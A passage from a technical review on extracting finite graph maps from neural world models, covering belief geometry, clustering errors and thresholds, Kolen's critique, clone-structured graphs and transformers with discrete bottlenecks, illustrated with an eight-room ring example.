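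A model can also represent its beliefs about different things separately. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers to predict two simulated agents that respond to each other, each with its own hidden state. Linear probes recovered the belief about each agent from a separate subspace with an *R²* of at least 0.992. Replacing one of these beliefs closed about 98% of the gap between the model's original predictions and those for the inserted belief, though this kind of control did not work for every pair of agents they tried. The transformers only observed the agents and chose no actions.

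If the beliefs separate in this way, each part has its own small simplex, whose corners would be the nodes of a small graph.

A probe can also suggest uncertainty where there should be none. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model moving through a small grid that it could see in full at every step, so the correct belief was always a single cell. In states the probe hadn't seen in training, its top prediction for the location was right 35% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 13% afterwards. The probe's probabilities also became more spread out, while the model's actions became more consistent with them. The spread may mean only that the location was harder to decode from those latent states, so it isn't a reliable measure of the model's own uncertainty.

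### Getting back to the nodes

The simplest way to remove uncertain beliefs is to discard the early steps of each walk. On the ring, this works well for an agent that chooses its direction at random. The probability that it is still uncertain falls from 75% after the first observation to about 2% after ten moves. On average, only 2.5 observations per walk leave it uncertain, however long the walk is, but that is still almost a quarter of the data in records of ten observations. The transformers of Dedieu and colleagues use a finite list of codes, some of which likewise occur mainly early in a walk.

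A fixed cutoff fails if the agent shuttles between rooms 3 and 4, because the agent never finds out where it is. A better criterion is the structure of the 12-node graph. Edges lead from the uncertain nodes to the certain ones but never back, so the eight rooms are the part of the graph that an agent can't leave. An analyst can find this part without knowing the rooms in advance. The method requires reliable moves and observations, because a single false edge back to an uncertain node would make it fail. It doesn't help on Mess3, where the uncertainty never ends.

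Another option is to keep only latent states that are nearly certain about the agent's position, wherever they occur. Confidence in the next colour is not a sufficient measure of this certainty, because the belief {3, 7} predicts red with certainty in both directions. Checking predictions two moves ahead reveals all four uncertain beliefs on the ring. In an environment with random outcomes, however, predictions can be uncertain even when the latent state identifies the agent's position.

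The threshold also matters where some uncertainty always remains. In the version of Mess3 used by Shai and colleagues, a threshold of 0.95 leaves three groups of beliefs, one near each corner. These are the right nodes, but the graph has no edges between them. After a switch from A to B, the belief needs several steps to cross from one corner to the other, and the threshold removes the steps in between. The analyst would have to join the steps on either side of each gap, which gives little information about how long a single transition takes. In the noisier setting from Piotrowski and colleagues, no belief exceeds 0.82, so the same threshold removes all the data.

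The remaining option uses the uncertain beliefs instead of discarding them. If a network codes beliefs linearly, every latent state is a mixture of the corners of a simplex, and each corner is a node of the graph. On the ring, the belief {3, 7} lies halfway between the corners for rooms 3 and 7, so it doesn't add a corner. The edges can be found from how the beliefs update. The average of the possible next beliefs, weighted by the probability of each observation, is the current belief moved one step along the graph. With enough different beliefs, an analyst can solve for the transition probabilities, even if the agent is never certain where it is.

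Distances in coordinates fitted this way also have a meaning that raw latent distances lack, because two histories with nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions, as Shai and colleagues note in their 2026 work on factored processes. But the regressions described above found the simplex by fitting known beliefs, and calculating those beliefs requires already having the graph.

Without that knowledge, the corners may not be unique. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models, the class to which Mess3 belongs, can generate the same process. In their version of Mess3, the most extreme beliefs are close to 0.989 for one state and 0.005 for each of the others. We can build another model whose three hidden states correspond to these mixtures. It has a different graph, because it can't emit an A while moving from state A to state B, as the original can. But it gives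 every sequence of letters exactly the same probability, so we couldn't tell from any amount of data which model is right. The ring is a better case, because its moves and colours are reliable and the agent reaches all eight corners.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find corners without labels. The method groups the features of a sparse autoencoder and searches for extreme points that can be mixed to rebuild the other latent states. On a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once, it found a separate group for each process. The match with the true beliefs ranged from an *R²* of 0.31 to 0.89, with an average of 0.61.

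The evidence from a full language model, Gemma-2-9B, is more tentative. Levinson selected 13 groups of features that each seemed to form a simplex. Five of them passed at least one of two tests of whether position in the simplex predicts the next token better than any single feature does. None of three random control groups passed either test. In one of the five, most of the examples near any corner were near the same one, which had no recognisable meaning. That corner may represent a common default rather than a hidden state.

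Something similar could happen on the ring if a network doesn't mix its codes linearly. For example, it might use a separate direction to represent uncertainty about the agent's location. The uncertain beliefs would then lie outside the simplex, and a search for corners would report a ninth room.

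## How the choice of clusters creates false nodes and edges

A network can encode the eight rooms of the ring well and still yield a graph with seven or nine nodes, or with too many edges. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst specifies, whatever the vectors look like. Besides splits, the extracted graph can then contain *merges*, where several true nodes appear as one, and *false edges*, which are transitions that do not exist in the environment.

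### What each error does to a plan

Merging rooms 3 and 7 creates a false two-move route from room 2 to room 6. The transitions that form this route are too common to be filtered out as noise. In a record of 16,000 random steps, the agent makes each of the ring's 16 moves about 1,000 times, so the merged node has about 1,000 clockwise moves to room 4 and another 1,000 to room 8.

Under Wang and colleagues' rule of keeping only the most frequent transition, chance would largely determine whether the merged node's clockwise edge leads to room 4 or room 8. Suppose the graph keeps the edges to room 4 (clockwise) and room 2 (counterclockwise). A clockwise walk from room 6 then goes through the merged node to rooms 4 and 5 and back to room 6, without reaching room 8. The graph's shortest route from room 6 to room 8 takes four moves, one clockwise and three counterclockwise, instead of two clockwise.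 In the building, those four moves lead from room 6 to room 4.

Splitting a room into two clusters can remove real routes from the graph. Suppose each room's latent states form two groups, one for each direction of arrival, and the agent never turned round during a recorded walk. Each group then has only one outgoing edge. If the agent has just walked clockwise into room 3, the graph has no edge back to room 2, and the only route there continues clockwise around the ring, which takes seven moves instead of one. Merging the two groups would restore the edge, but the record contains no evidence that they have the same futures, because the agent never tried the same move from both.

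Assigning even a small share of latent states to the wrong node can fill the graph with false edges. Each of the eight nodes has two actions and eight possible destinations, counting itself, which makes 128 possible edges, of which 16 are true and 112 are false. If the extraction map assigns 1% of the latent states, or 160, to a random wrong node, each one adds two false counts, one for the move into it and one for the move out of it. The 112 false edges then receive 320 counts, an average of 2.9 each. The chance that a particular false edge receives none is *e*^(−2.86), or about 6%, so about 106 of the 112 appear in the graph. A path-finding program would find a one-move route between almost any two rooms, although the average distance on the real ring is 2.3 moves.

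### Thresholds on transition counts

The usual remedy is to drop rare transitions. Requiring at least 20 counts per edge works well in this example, because each true edge has nearly 1,000 and the largest false edge is unlikely to have more than ten.

The threshold works less well if the errors have a pattern. Suppose all 160 misassigned latent states belong to room 3 and end up in the node for room 7, which seems more realistic for two rooms that look alike. The 320 false counts then fall on only four edges, with 80 each. All four edges exceed the threshold and bring back the false two-move route from room 2 to room 6.

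A threshold can also remove a true passage. Suppose room 2 has a hatch to room 6, with its own action, and the agent uses it ten times in the record. A minimum of 20 counts deletes it. The analyst could instead judge each edge by its share, the fraction of times that taking the action in the first node led to the second. The hatch has a share of 100%, so the analyst would keep it. But there is about a 10% chance that the map misassigns at least one of the ten latent states from which the agent used the hatch. If one of them is assigned to the node for room 5, the graph shows a false hatch from that room, also with a share of 100%.

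Shares don't help distinguish rare outcomes of common moves from false edges. If a loose floorboard in room 8 dropped the agent into room 4 on one clockwise move in 500, the record would contain about two falls, fewer than the average number of transitions recorded for a false edge. Recording ten times as many steps would raise both numbers tenfold, so the analyst still couldn't tell the real edge from the false ones.

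### Kolen's two arguments

In the cases so far, a correct partition exists but the analyst fails to find it. Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that for some networks no finite partition is correct.

Kolen's first example is a network with three units and no input, which outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01, all of which gave the output A. After 17 steps, some gave A and others B. By 50 steps, the points had spread over the network's whole attractor, the region where its latent states stay in the long run. If an analyst had put the original points in one node, that node would eventually have led to several others, with no input to explain the difference.

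A simpler system that Kolen also uses shows why smaller regions don't help. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. Suppose the range is divided into thirds, called A, B and C. A number in A stays in A if it is below 1/6 and otherwise moves to B, so node A has two outgoing edges, and the graph doesn't determine which one the system follows. A finer division has the same problem, because doubling stretches the widest interval to twice its width, and the result is too wide to fit in any one interval.

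The argument holds only if small differences grow and the growing differences affect the output. A network on the ring could have a chaotic unit that affects neither its decoder nor its other units. A partition of the states by room, regardless of that unit's value, would still commute with every move.

Kolen's second argument is about measurement. For example, an observer might check a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel at regular intervals and write *r* or *l*, depending on whether the dot is in the right or left half. If the wheel turns 55 degrees between checks, the dot spends three or four checks in each half, and the record consists of the blocks *rrrlll*, *rrrllll* and *rrrrlll*.

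Kolen then collects the blocks from many wheels with different speeds. The runs can be of any length, but the number of *l*s is always within one of the number of *r*s. No finite automaton can recognise this collection, because it would have to count arbitrarily long runs. Describing it requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful. If the observer divides each wheel into three regions instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough. The wheels are the same, so Kolen attributes the apparent complexity to how the observer measures them.

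This argument depends on considering the whole population of wheels, because a single wheel produces at most three kinds of block, or seven with three regions, and a finite automaton can recognise any finite list of blocks. The argument therefore applies less to one trained network in one environment.

A milder problem occurs on the ring if the analyst records only one yes-or-no fact about each colour. Recording whether the room is red gives a minimal graph with two nodes, because red rooms alternate with the others. Recording whether it is either yellow or blue gives four nodes, and recording whether it is yellow gives all eight. All three graphs are deterministic and correct about the fact they record. The choice of what to record is less arbitrary for a world model than for a wheel, though, because the model predicts a definite set of observations, and the test for whether two states have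 the same futures can use all of them.

Kolen makes an exception for engineers who want only the automaton and will discard the network. They can test the automaton against the environment, regardless of the network's dynamics. His objections therefore apply mainly to the claim that a graph accurately describes the model.

### Robust networks and noise

A theorem published three years later limits the first argument. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its latent space to mimic the states of the minimal machine. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on recurrent networks, states more precisely that if the computation is robust, each state has its own closed region with a non-empty interior, and the regions don't overlap. A latent state inside such a region can therefore shift slightly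 without changing nodes. In the same text, each input must also carry all points in a region into a single region, which is the commuting condition for an extraction map.

Casey's theorem assumes that the network performs a finite-state computation, but analysts often want to find out whether it does. The theorem also allows regions to have awkward shapes and narrow gaps between them, so k-means may fail to find them even when they exist.

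Noise gives some reason to expect finite behaviour. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that arbitrarily small analog noise reduces the power of analog computing models to that of finite automata. A network like Kolen's can magnify tiny differences, but differences no larger than the noise can't carry reliable information. The result is reassuring in principle, although a finite automaton can still have far too many states to draw.

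*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* shows how noise can produce a small number of states. The researchers added noise to the units' inputs during training. A unit's output hardly responds to its input when the output is close to −1 or 1, so the active units moved to those values, where the noise did little harm. When the researchers pushed latent states out of their clusters, the states returned within a few steps, whereas nearby points in Kolen's network drift apart. After training on strings of at most 100 symbols, the networks remained fully accurate on strings of a million. A standard LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, began to fail after about 300,000 symbols on one of the languages.

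Networks trained without noise are less predictable. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained networks with two-dimensional latent states on small samples from seven languages and tested whether each network behaved like a finite automaton. They covered the plane with a grid and started with two regions, one where the network accepts a string and one where it rejects it. They split any region from which the same symbol led to different regions, and repeated this until no more splits were needed. The network's outputs therefore determined the regions, and distance mattered only in rounding to the nearest grid point. If a network behaves like a finite automaton, the graph should stop growing as the grid becomes finer.

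When five of the seven networks had just learned their training strings, their graphs kept growing as the grid got finer. One graph went from 2,052 states on a 200-by-200 grid to 7,248 on a 500-by-500 grid. With more training, this network and one other settled into small, stable graphs. Between one pass through the data and the next, the weights moved by only 0.004, yet a graph with thousands of states changed to the correct one with four. The other three networks hadn't settled after 10,000 passes. Kolen's worry was therefore justified for some trained networks, at least when the training data were very sparse.

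Another of Blair and Pollack's networks had latent states scattered over the plane with no obvious clusters, but their method still extracted a graph with seven states, three more than necessary. So a network can behave like a finite automaton without forming visible clusters. The method is impractical for larger networks because it covers the latent space with a grid of points. With 500 points along each axis, a ten-dimensional space would need about 10²⁷ points.

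### Clusters in 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues tested the clustering approach on a much larger scale, using 59 languages whose minimal automata had at most 12 states. They trained 1,416 recurrent networks of four types and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They recorded about 10,000 latent states from each network and labelled each state with the automaton's true state.

Their *ambiguity* score measures how far a cluster mixes different true states. Write *p(q)* for the share of the cluster's vectors that belong to state *q*, and *N* for the number of states. The cluster's ambiguity is

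*−Σ p(q) · log p(q)*, with logarithms to base *N*.

A cluster's score is 0 if all its vectors belong to one state and 1 if every state has an equal share. On the ring, a cluster with half its vectors from room 3 and half from room 7 scores log₈ 2, or one third. The score for a whole clustering is the average over its clusters, weighted by their size, and a clustering is perfect if this average is 0.

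| Method | Uses true labels | Average number of clusters | Networks with a perfect result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 8 | 91% |
| K-means, one cluster per state | no | 8 | 4% |
| K-means, four clusters per state | no | 33 | 32% |
| K-means, eight clusters per state | no | 67 | 58% |
| Mean shift, best setting | no | 391 | 99% |

Logistic regression learns flat boundaries from the labels, and its success shows that the true states were separable in most of the networks. K-means almost never found these boundaries when it had the correct number of clusters. One reason may be that the networks, like the researchers' hand-built ones, kept a separate cluster for each pair of state and latest symbol. The researchers also trained 95 networks starting from noisy versions of the hand-built weights. K-means with six clusters per state was perfect for 90 of them, and their languages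 had at most six symbols.

The ambiguity score favours large numbers of clusters, which may be why mean shift, a method that looks for places where the vectors are dense, appears to beat even the supervised method. A clustering with one vector in each cluster always gets a perfect score of 0, and even a meaningless clustering can score well if its clusters are small. If we paired the ring's latent states at random, an eighth of the pairs would come from the same room and score 0, and the rest would score one third, for an average of only 0.29.

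The best mean-shift setting produced as many as 1,448 clusters from about 2,500 vectors, or fewer than two vectors per cluster. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that it hardly grouped the vectors in many cases, which makes high accuracy trivial. High accuracy means more at the average of 391 clusters, or about six vectors each, because six vectors chosen at random would rarely belong to the same state. But with two possible symbols, each cluster would still have only about three outgoing transitions per symbol, too few for a threshold to separate true edges from false ones.

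The measured ambiguity also depends on whether clusters are weighted by size. For one setting of DBSCAN, another density-based method, the ambiguity was 0.002 when every cluster counted equally and 0.179 when larger clusters counted for more. Equal weighting hid the mixing in the larger clusters because many of the small ones were pure.

A moderate excess of clusters can still be useful if the analyst minimises the graph afterwards. When every cluster is pure, a cluster's transitions for a given symbol may lead to several clusters, but these all belong to the same true state, so the analyst can keep only the most frequent transition without introducing an error. If a cluster mixes states, the same rule can delete a true edge, as it did when rooms 3 and 7 shared a node.

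### Choosing the number of clusters without labels

An analyst with no reference graph can't calculate ambiguity. Marzouk reports that no method is known for setting the resolution of a partition in advance, so researchers try several values. For k-means, the general rule is to choose a rather large number of clusters and then minimise the result.

Transition counts can help distinguish merged nodes from false edges. On the ring, if a node merges rooms 3 and 7, half of its clockwise moves lead to room 4 and half to room 8. A false edge caused by random errors accounts for only about 0.3% of the moves for its node and action. An even split suggests a merge, and the analyst can divide the node and count again. This test is unreliable if the environment is random, because a move that really can lead to either of two rooms produces the same counts.

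It also helps to increase the number of clusters and check whether the minimised graph stays the same, much as Blair and Pollack did with their grids. Even a graph with a single node can be stable, so the graph should also predict the observations on walks that the analyst didn't use to build it.

A well-known theorem might seem to rule out any satisfactory choice. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method based only on the distances between points can satisfy all of these conditions:

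- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the clusters unchanged.
- *Richness*: every possible grouping of the points is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them leaves the clusters unchanged.

Richness, scale invariance and consistency conflict. By richness, the clustering method must put every point in its own cluster for some set of distances, and all the points in one cluster for another set. If we multiply the second set by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the corresponding distance in the first. By scale invariance, all the points still belong to one cluster. But we could also get these distances by increasing those in the first set, where every distance was between clusters. Consistency then requires every point to have its own cluster,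 which is a contradiction.

The theorem limits graph extraction less than it seems to. Fixing the number of clusters violates richness, but some methods then satisfy the other two conditions. Consistency is also a questionable requirement. If room 3's vectors form two loose groups, one for each direction of arrival, shrinking the distances within each group can make two clusters a better description than one. Most importantly, the theorem covers only methods that rely on distances alone. An analyst of a world model can also use the model's transitions and predictions to reject a partition that merges rooms 3 and 7, however compact its clusters are.

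### Graphs from game-playing agents

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* uses a small autoencoder instead of clustering. The autoencoder's middle units can only have the values −1, 0 and 1. The researchers trained it to reproduce the latent states of an already trained network, then inserted it into that network's memory loop. When performance fell, they retrained the combined network to match the original network's choice of actions. Each combination of middle-unit values that occurred became a node.

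This method doesn't require the analyst to choose a number of clusters, but the number of middle units matters in much the same way. One test language consisted of strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. With eight units, the method produced 192 nodes, which minimisation reduced to 115, and the resulting machine was 96% accurate. With sixteen units, it produced 316 nodes, which minimisation reduced to the correct four.

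The coarser partition therefore produced a much larger final graph. Blair and Pollack's network without visible clusters showed the same pattern, with 21 states on the coarse grid and seven on the fine one. This probably happens because a coarse partition merges latent states with different futures, which creates contradictory transitions that minimisation can't remove. So an unexpectedly large graph can mean that the partition has too few regions.

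The researchers then applied the method to networks that played six Atari video games. For Pong, it produced about 380 nodes, which minimisation reduced to three or four without lowering the score. For Breakout, the original network scored 773 points, but none of the extracted machines scored more than 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine didn't press it. The autoencoder had reproduced such rare moments poorly, so the machine lost an essential move because it was rare, just as a threshold would delete the hatch.

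*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* raises the separate problem that minimisation may merge too many nodes. In the minimal graph for Pong, a single node covered frames that looked unrelated to a human observer. Sparse data may be partly responsible. One Pong graph had 383 nodes and 369 distinct observations, and the recorded games contained only a small fraction of the more than 141,000 possible combinations. The minimisation algorithm allows for missing combinations, so it can merge two nodes with the same action if no recorded data conflicts with the merger. The walks without turns on the ring left a similar gap in the data.

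The researchers therefore kept the large graphs and looked for decision points, the nodes where the next node depends on the observation. They removed the branches at these points one at a time, redirected the machine to the most frequent branch, and kept each removal if the score did not drop. In all seven Atari games they studied, this eliminated every decision point without reducing the score. In one of their Pong graphs, the only important decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, which had no apparent strategic value.

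Pruning also made the results less dependent on the size of the autoencoder. The graphs for Space Invaders had 102 decision points with one size and 35 with another, and pruning removed them all. For Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a jointed arm upwards, graphs with 12 and 42 nodes both shrank to four nodes.

A pruned graph shows what the agent needs to reach its score, but it doesn't accurately describe the model, because the network still follows the branches that the researchers deleted. In Pong, the earlier study found that the policy needed no memory because the current observation determined the action, while the later one found that it needed no observations because a fixed sequence of actions was enough. Both can be right, because in a game without randomness the screen and the time elapsed may provide the same information.

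Randomness makes such graphs much harder to simplify. In a simulated moon landing, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points with one autoencoder and 230 of 249 with another. In the Atari games with added randomness, the graphs from different episodes had few nodes in common. The researchers suggest that their method may fail to group equivalent latent states, or that the networks may store many separate action sequences and follow whichever best fits the current situation. Comparing futures, as the more recent *ATLAS* does for agents, could help decide between these explanations.

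## What changes when a model is trained with discrete states

Choosing clusters is difficult because the analyst has to divide a latent space that the network never had to divide. Training the model to use a finite set of states removes some of the obstacles to reading a graph, but turns others into settings that someone has to choose before training.

### Clustering during training

Training networks with discrete states dates from the early 1990s. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, pointed out that latent states may not form clusters if training ignores the later clustering step. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) had built a network that rounded its latent state after every symbol, moving it to the nearest point whose coordinates were all 0 or 1. But with rounding, most small changes to the weights have no effect, and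 a few make the state jump to a different point. Gradient descent can't train such a network, because it relies on small changes having small effects.

Das and Mozer made the rounding gradual. They assumed that each latent vector *h* is one of a finite set of true states, blurred by Gaussian noise. Their network calculates the probability of each true state and replaces *h* with the weighted average

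*h̄ = Σᵢ P(i | h) · cᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is the centre of state *i*. Suppose rooms 3 and 7 of the ring have equally likely centres at 0 and 3 on a line, and *h* is 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, room 3 gets a weight of 0.82 and the average is 0.55. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the average is 0.007, which is almost exactly the centre for room 3. The assumed noise shrinks as the network's error falls, so the states become discrete by the end of training. A penalty also encourages the network to drop centres it doesn't need.

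On seven small languages of 0s and 1s, these networks misclassified fewer new strings than networks with no clustering, with strict rounding or with clustering after training. In this comparison, Das and Mozer didn't check whether the learned states matched those of the correct automaton. They also reported much better predictions on records of a software project, although they thought these records were unlikely to have a compact finite-state description. So a discrete model can predict well even where there may be no small graph to find.

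### Clone-structured graphs

The model in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) has no continuous latent state. It is a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states follow one another with certain probabilities and each state produces an observation. Each observation has a fixed set of hidden states, called its *clones*, which never produce any other observation, so training only has to learn the transition probabilities.

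On the ring, an analyst might allocate four clones to each colour, or 16 in total. A perfect map needs eight of them: one yellow, one blue, two green and four red. The training method, *expectation-maximisation*, repeats two steps:

1. Use the current transition probabilities to calculate how likely each pair of successive clones is at every step of the record, given all the observations before and after it.
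2. Add up these probabilities as fractional counts, and set each transition probability to its share of the counts.

A simplified case shows how two green clones come to represent rooms 3 and 7. All walks are clockwise, and half pass through each room. In room 3, the agent saw yellow two moves earlier and will see blue two moves later. In room 7, it saw blue two moves earlier and will see yellow two moves later. Suppose the first clone happens to start with a probability of 0.6 for yellow before and 0.6 for blue after, and the second with 0.4 for each. For a walk through room 3, the first clone's score is 0.6² = 0.36 and the second's is 0.4² = 0.16, so the first receives 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the count. The second receives the same share for walks through room 7.

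After this round, the first clone's probabilities rise from 0.6 to 0.69, then to 0.83, 0.96 and 0.998 over the next three rounds. If both clones start at exactly 0.5, they never separate, so training starts from random values.

A clone graph has no latent coordinates to stretch, and exchanging two clones of the same colour only renames nodes. But the graph can still represent one room with two clones. If two clones of room 3 have the same outgoing transitions, every record has the same probability as it would with a single clone, so a good fit to the data doesn't guarantee the minimal graph.

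George and colleagues trained a model with 360 hidden states on a random walk of 50,000 steps through a room of 6 by 8 places with four different observations. The most probable path through the hidden states used exactly 48 of them, the smallest possible number, though redundant clones remained in some other experiments. The method also worked in a room of the same size where most places looked identical, but in a similar room of 9 by 11, it couldn't tell some places in the middle apart.

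The agent's habits can also affect the number of clones. The model of George and colleagues predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. When an agent always walked a figure of eight, the model learned separate clones for the shared corridor, depending on whether the agent was about to turn left or right. These clones help predict the agent's actions, but they make one corridor appear as separate places in the graph.

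In another experiment, the agent ran four laps of a track with 12 places and then received a reward. The model learned 48 clones, one for each place in each lap. The extra nodes are justified because the same place has different futures on different laps, and only the fourth lap leads to the reward. Raju and colleagues therefore advise reading a clone as a response to a sequence of observations rather than to a location.

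Clone graphs handle uncertainty better than clustering does because the belief state is kept separately, as a list of probabilities over the clones. An agent on the ring that has seen only red spreads its belief over the red clones, so the four uncertain beliefs don't become extra nodes. The agent still has to find out where it is before it can use the map. In *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments*, Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues (2023) used clone graphs to compare a greedy planner with one that also chose moves for the information they would provide. The greedy planner did as well as the other in a small room with distinctive corners, but in a highly ambiguous maze the information-seeking planner located itself significantly faster.

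The graph is also flat, with a separate state for each combination of variables. Raju and colleagues found four clones for each location in a room, one for each direction the agent could face. The building with four headings and a door would need at least 64 clones, and the model would not separate them into three smaller graphs for location, heading and the door. Ten more doors would multiply the number of states by 1,024 and the size of a full transition table by about a million.

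### Maps from images

A clone graph needs a fixed list of possible observations, but a camera almost never records the same image twice. In July 2026, Nikzad and colleagues published a version that learns the list and the map together. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and *vector quantisation* replaces the vector with the nearest entry in a small learned list of codes. Each code has its own set of clones.

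Choosing the nearest code, like rounding, gives no useful gradient for training the encoder. The researchers used a common workaround that calculates the encoder's gradient as if this step left the vector unchanged. They also rewrote the clone graph's calculations so that it could be trained by gradient descent instead of expectation-maximisation. During joint training, the clone graph received a probability for every code, so its prediction errors could also be used to improve the encoder.

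When the researchers simply added the two training objectives, the encoder's codes collapsed. The map's loss grew with the length of the walk and overwhelmed the loss for reconstructing images. Averaging the map's loss over the steps and introducing it gradually helped prevent the collapse.

The model was tested in four grid environments. Each place had a digit, and every visit showed a new handwritten image of that digit. *Precision* in the table is the share of the map's edges that exist in the environment.

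| Environment | Places | Different digits | Hidden states | Precision with all transitions above 1% | Precision on the most probable path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small room | 16 | 4 | 21 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Walled maze | 19 | 6 | 31 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Room with a uniform interior | 36 | 10 | 57 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 151 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Every true edge appeared in all eight maps. The cleaner maps come from finding the most probable sequence of hidden states for a new walk and keeping only the edges that account for more than 0.2% of its steps, or 20 uses in 10,000. Any cutoff from about 0.1% to 0.5% kept all the true edges in these environments. But the cutoff still depends on how often an edge is used, so it would delete the ring's hatch, which accounted for about 0.06% of the recorded steps.

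The researchers also chose the number of clones by hand. In the room with a uniform interior, one digit fills 16 places. They gave that digit 20 clones and every other digit four, which reduced the total from 201 states to 57 without losing any true edges. Choosing these numbers requires knowing roughly how often each observation repeats. On the ring, three red clones would be too few to give each of the four red rooms its own node. Nikzad and colleagues consider adding clones automatically during training to be the most immediate open problem.

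The precision scores don't show whether the graph has the right number of nodes, because before scoring a map, the researchers assigned each hidden state to the true place where it occurred most often. This step combined clones of the same place, and a typical place had between 1.5 and 1.7 of them. Someone without the floor plan would have to merge the clones by comparing what follows each one.

### A transformer with a discrete bottleneck

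Dedieu and colleagues kept the transformer and inserted a discrete step near its output. Their procedure for building a map has seven steps:

1. The transformer summarises the history up to the current observation as a vector of 256 numbers.
2. Vector quantisation replaces this vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes.
3. The model predicts the next observation from the code and the agent's next action, without any other access to the history. Training improves these predictions and moves the vectors and their codes closer together.
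4. After training, the researchers count how often each action leads from one code to another.
5. They remove transitions with low counts, and nodes with fewer than two incoming or outgoing neighbours.
6. They merge nodes that have the same neighbours.
7. They assign each discarded code to the remaining node with the most similar transition probabilities.

The states are discrete, but the transitions between them are not part of the network. The transformer computes each code from the full history, not from the previous code, so the architecture does not guarantee that assigning a node and then following an edge gives the same result as running the model for another step. The researchers have to find the edges by counting transitions between codes.

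Dedieu and colleagues compared three training objectives in the four-colour rooms of 15 by 20 places described earlier. Their edit distance measures how much the extracted graph would have to change to match the true one, and 0 is a perfect match.

| The code must predict | Correct next observations | Normalised edit distance | Problems with an improved route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next observation | 98.94% | 0.532 | 6.6% |
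| Next three observations | 99.06% | 0.124 | 99.6% |
| Next observation and next code | 98.74% | 0.118 | 99.2% |

As with rooms 3 and 7, one-step training does not require the code to distinguish places with identical neighbours. As a result, the path-finding program followed false shortcuts on all but the easiest problems. In a similar one-step model with four bottlenecks, the solved problems had optimal routes of about two moves, compared with an average of 11 for all the problems.

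Predicting three observations requires the code to record whether blue or yellow comes after two clockwise moves, which separates rooms 3 and 7. Three moves were also enough in the simulated rooms, where the repeated patch was 4 by 4 and every place in it was within two moves of the outside. In a 10 by 10 patch, the central places are five moves from the outside, so three-step training would not directly train the model to separate them from their counterparts in the other copy.

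Predicting the next code has no such fixed limit. Rooms 4 and 8 need different codes because one leads clockwise to blue and the other to yellow. Rooms 3 and 7 then need different codes so that the model can predict which of those codes comes next. In principle, such distinctions can spread backwards one move at a time, much as the standard algorithm for minimal graphs separates states by repeated splitting.

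Even a few merged nodes can make a map unreliable for finding routes. In rooms with 12 different observations, a one-step model with four bottlenecks had an edit distance of 0.033 but found improved routes for only 59% of the problems. The three-step version had a worse edit distance, 0.160, but found improved routes for 99.8%. In an example from Dedieu and colleagues, the one-step graph has four merged nodes, which hardly affect the edit distance, but each creates shortcuts in the graph between distant parts of the room.

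A graph has clear advantages when the codes are good. The three-step model could plan routes that avoided a chosen colour without further training. Replacing 10% of the training observations with random ones hardly affected its planning. A version with four bottlenecks, trained on more than 5,000 small rooms with the same pattern of repeated colours, could also accurately map rooms with new colours from a few walks.

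### Choices that remain

The transformer has 1,000 codes for 300 places, so the codes don't correspond one-to-one with the graph's nodes. Many codes are rare and occur mainly at the start of a walk, when the model can't yet determine the agent's position. A clone graph can represent this uncertainty as a distribution over its nodes, but a bottleneck that allows only one code at a time needs extra codes for it. The threshold on counts discards most of these extra codes, and the last step assigns each remaining code to a single place.

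This can make the agent appear to jump between unconnected nodes on the map. In one stretch of ten observations, it did so five times, even though the model predicted every observation correctly. Dedieu and colleagues attribute the jumps to their clustering steps. They expect a lower threshold to prevent the jumps but make the map less accurate. For a text data set, they used a threshold ratio of 0.001 instead of 0.1. The rule that every node needs two neighbours suits an open room, but it would remove the last node in a dead-end corridor.

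Using several bottlenecks adds another threshold. Each observation then has four codes, and the researchers merge two sets of codes if they differ in at most one position. Two sets that differ in two positions may each differ from a third set in only one, so grouping by similarity within a tolerance again fails to define clear groups.

When a model has four bottlenecks, they mostly repeat the same information rather than learn separate aspects of the state, so they don't factor the graph into smaller ones. A simple classifier could predict one code from the other three 85% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the codes were independent. Having four bottlenecks does make training easier. In simulated 3D rooms, three-step models with four bottlenecks predicted 99.8% of observations correctly, compared with 59% for models with one.

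### Discrete codes without a readable graph

DreamerV3 shows that discrete variables alone don't make a model's state readable. Its state, described by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), combines a vector from a recurrent network with a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of several classes. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the categorical variables among the design choices that stabilise training, which is a different purpose from mapping the environment.

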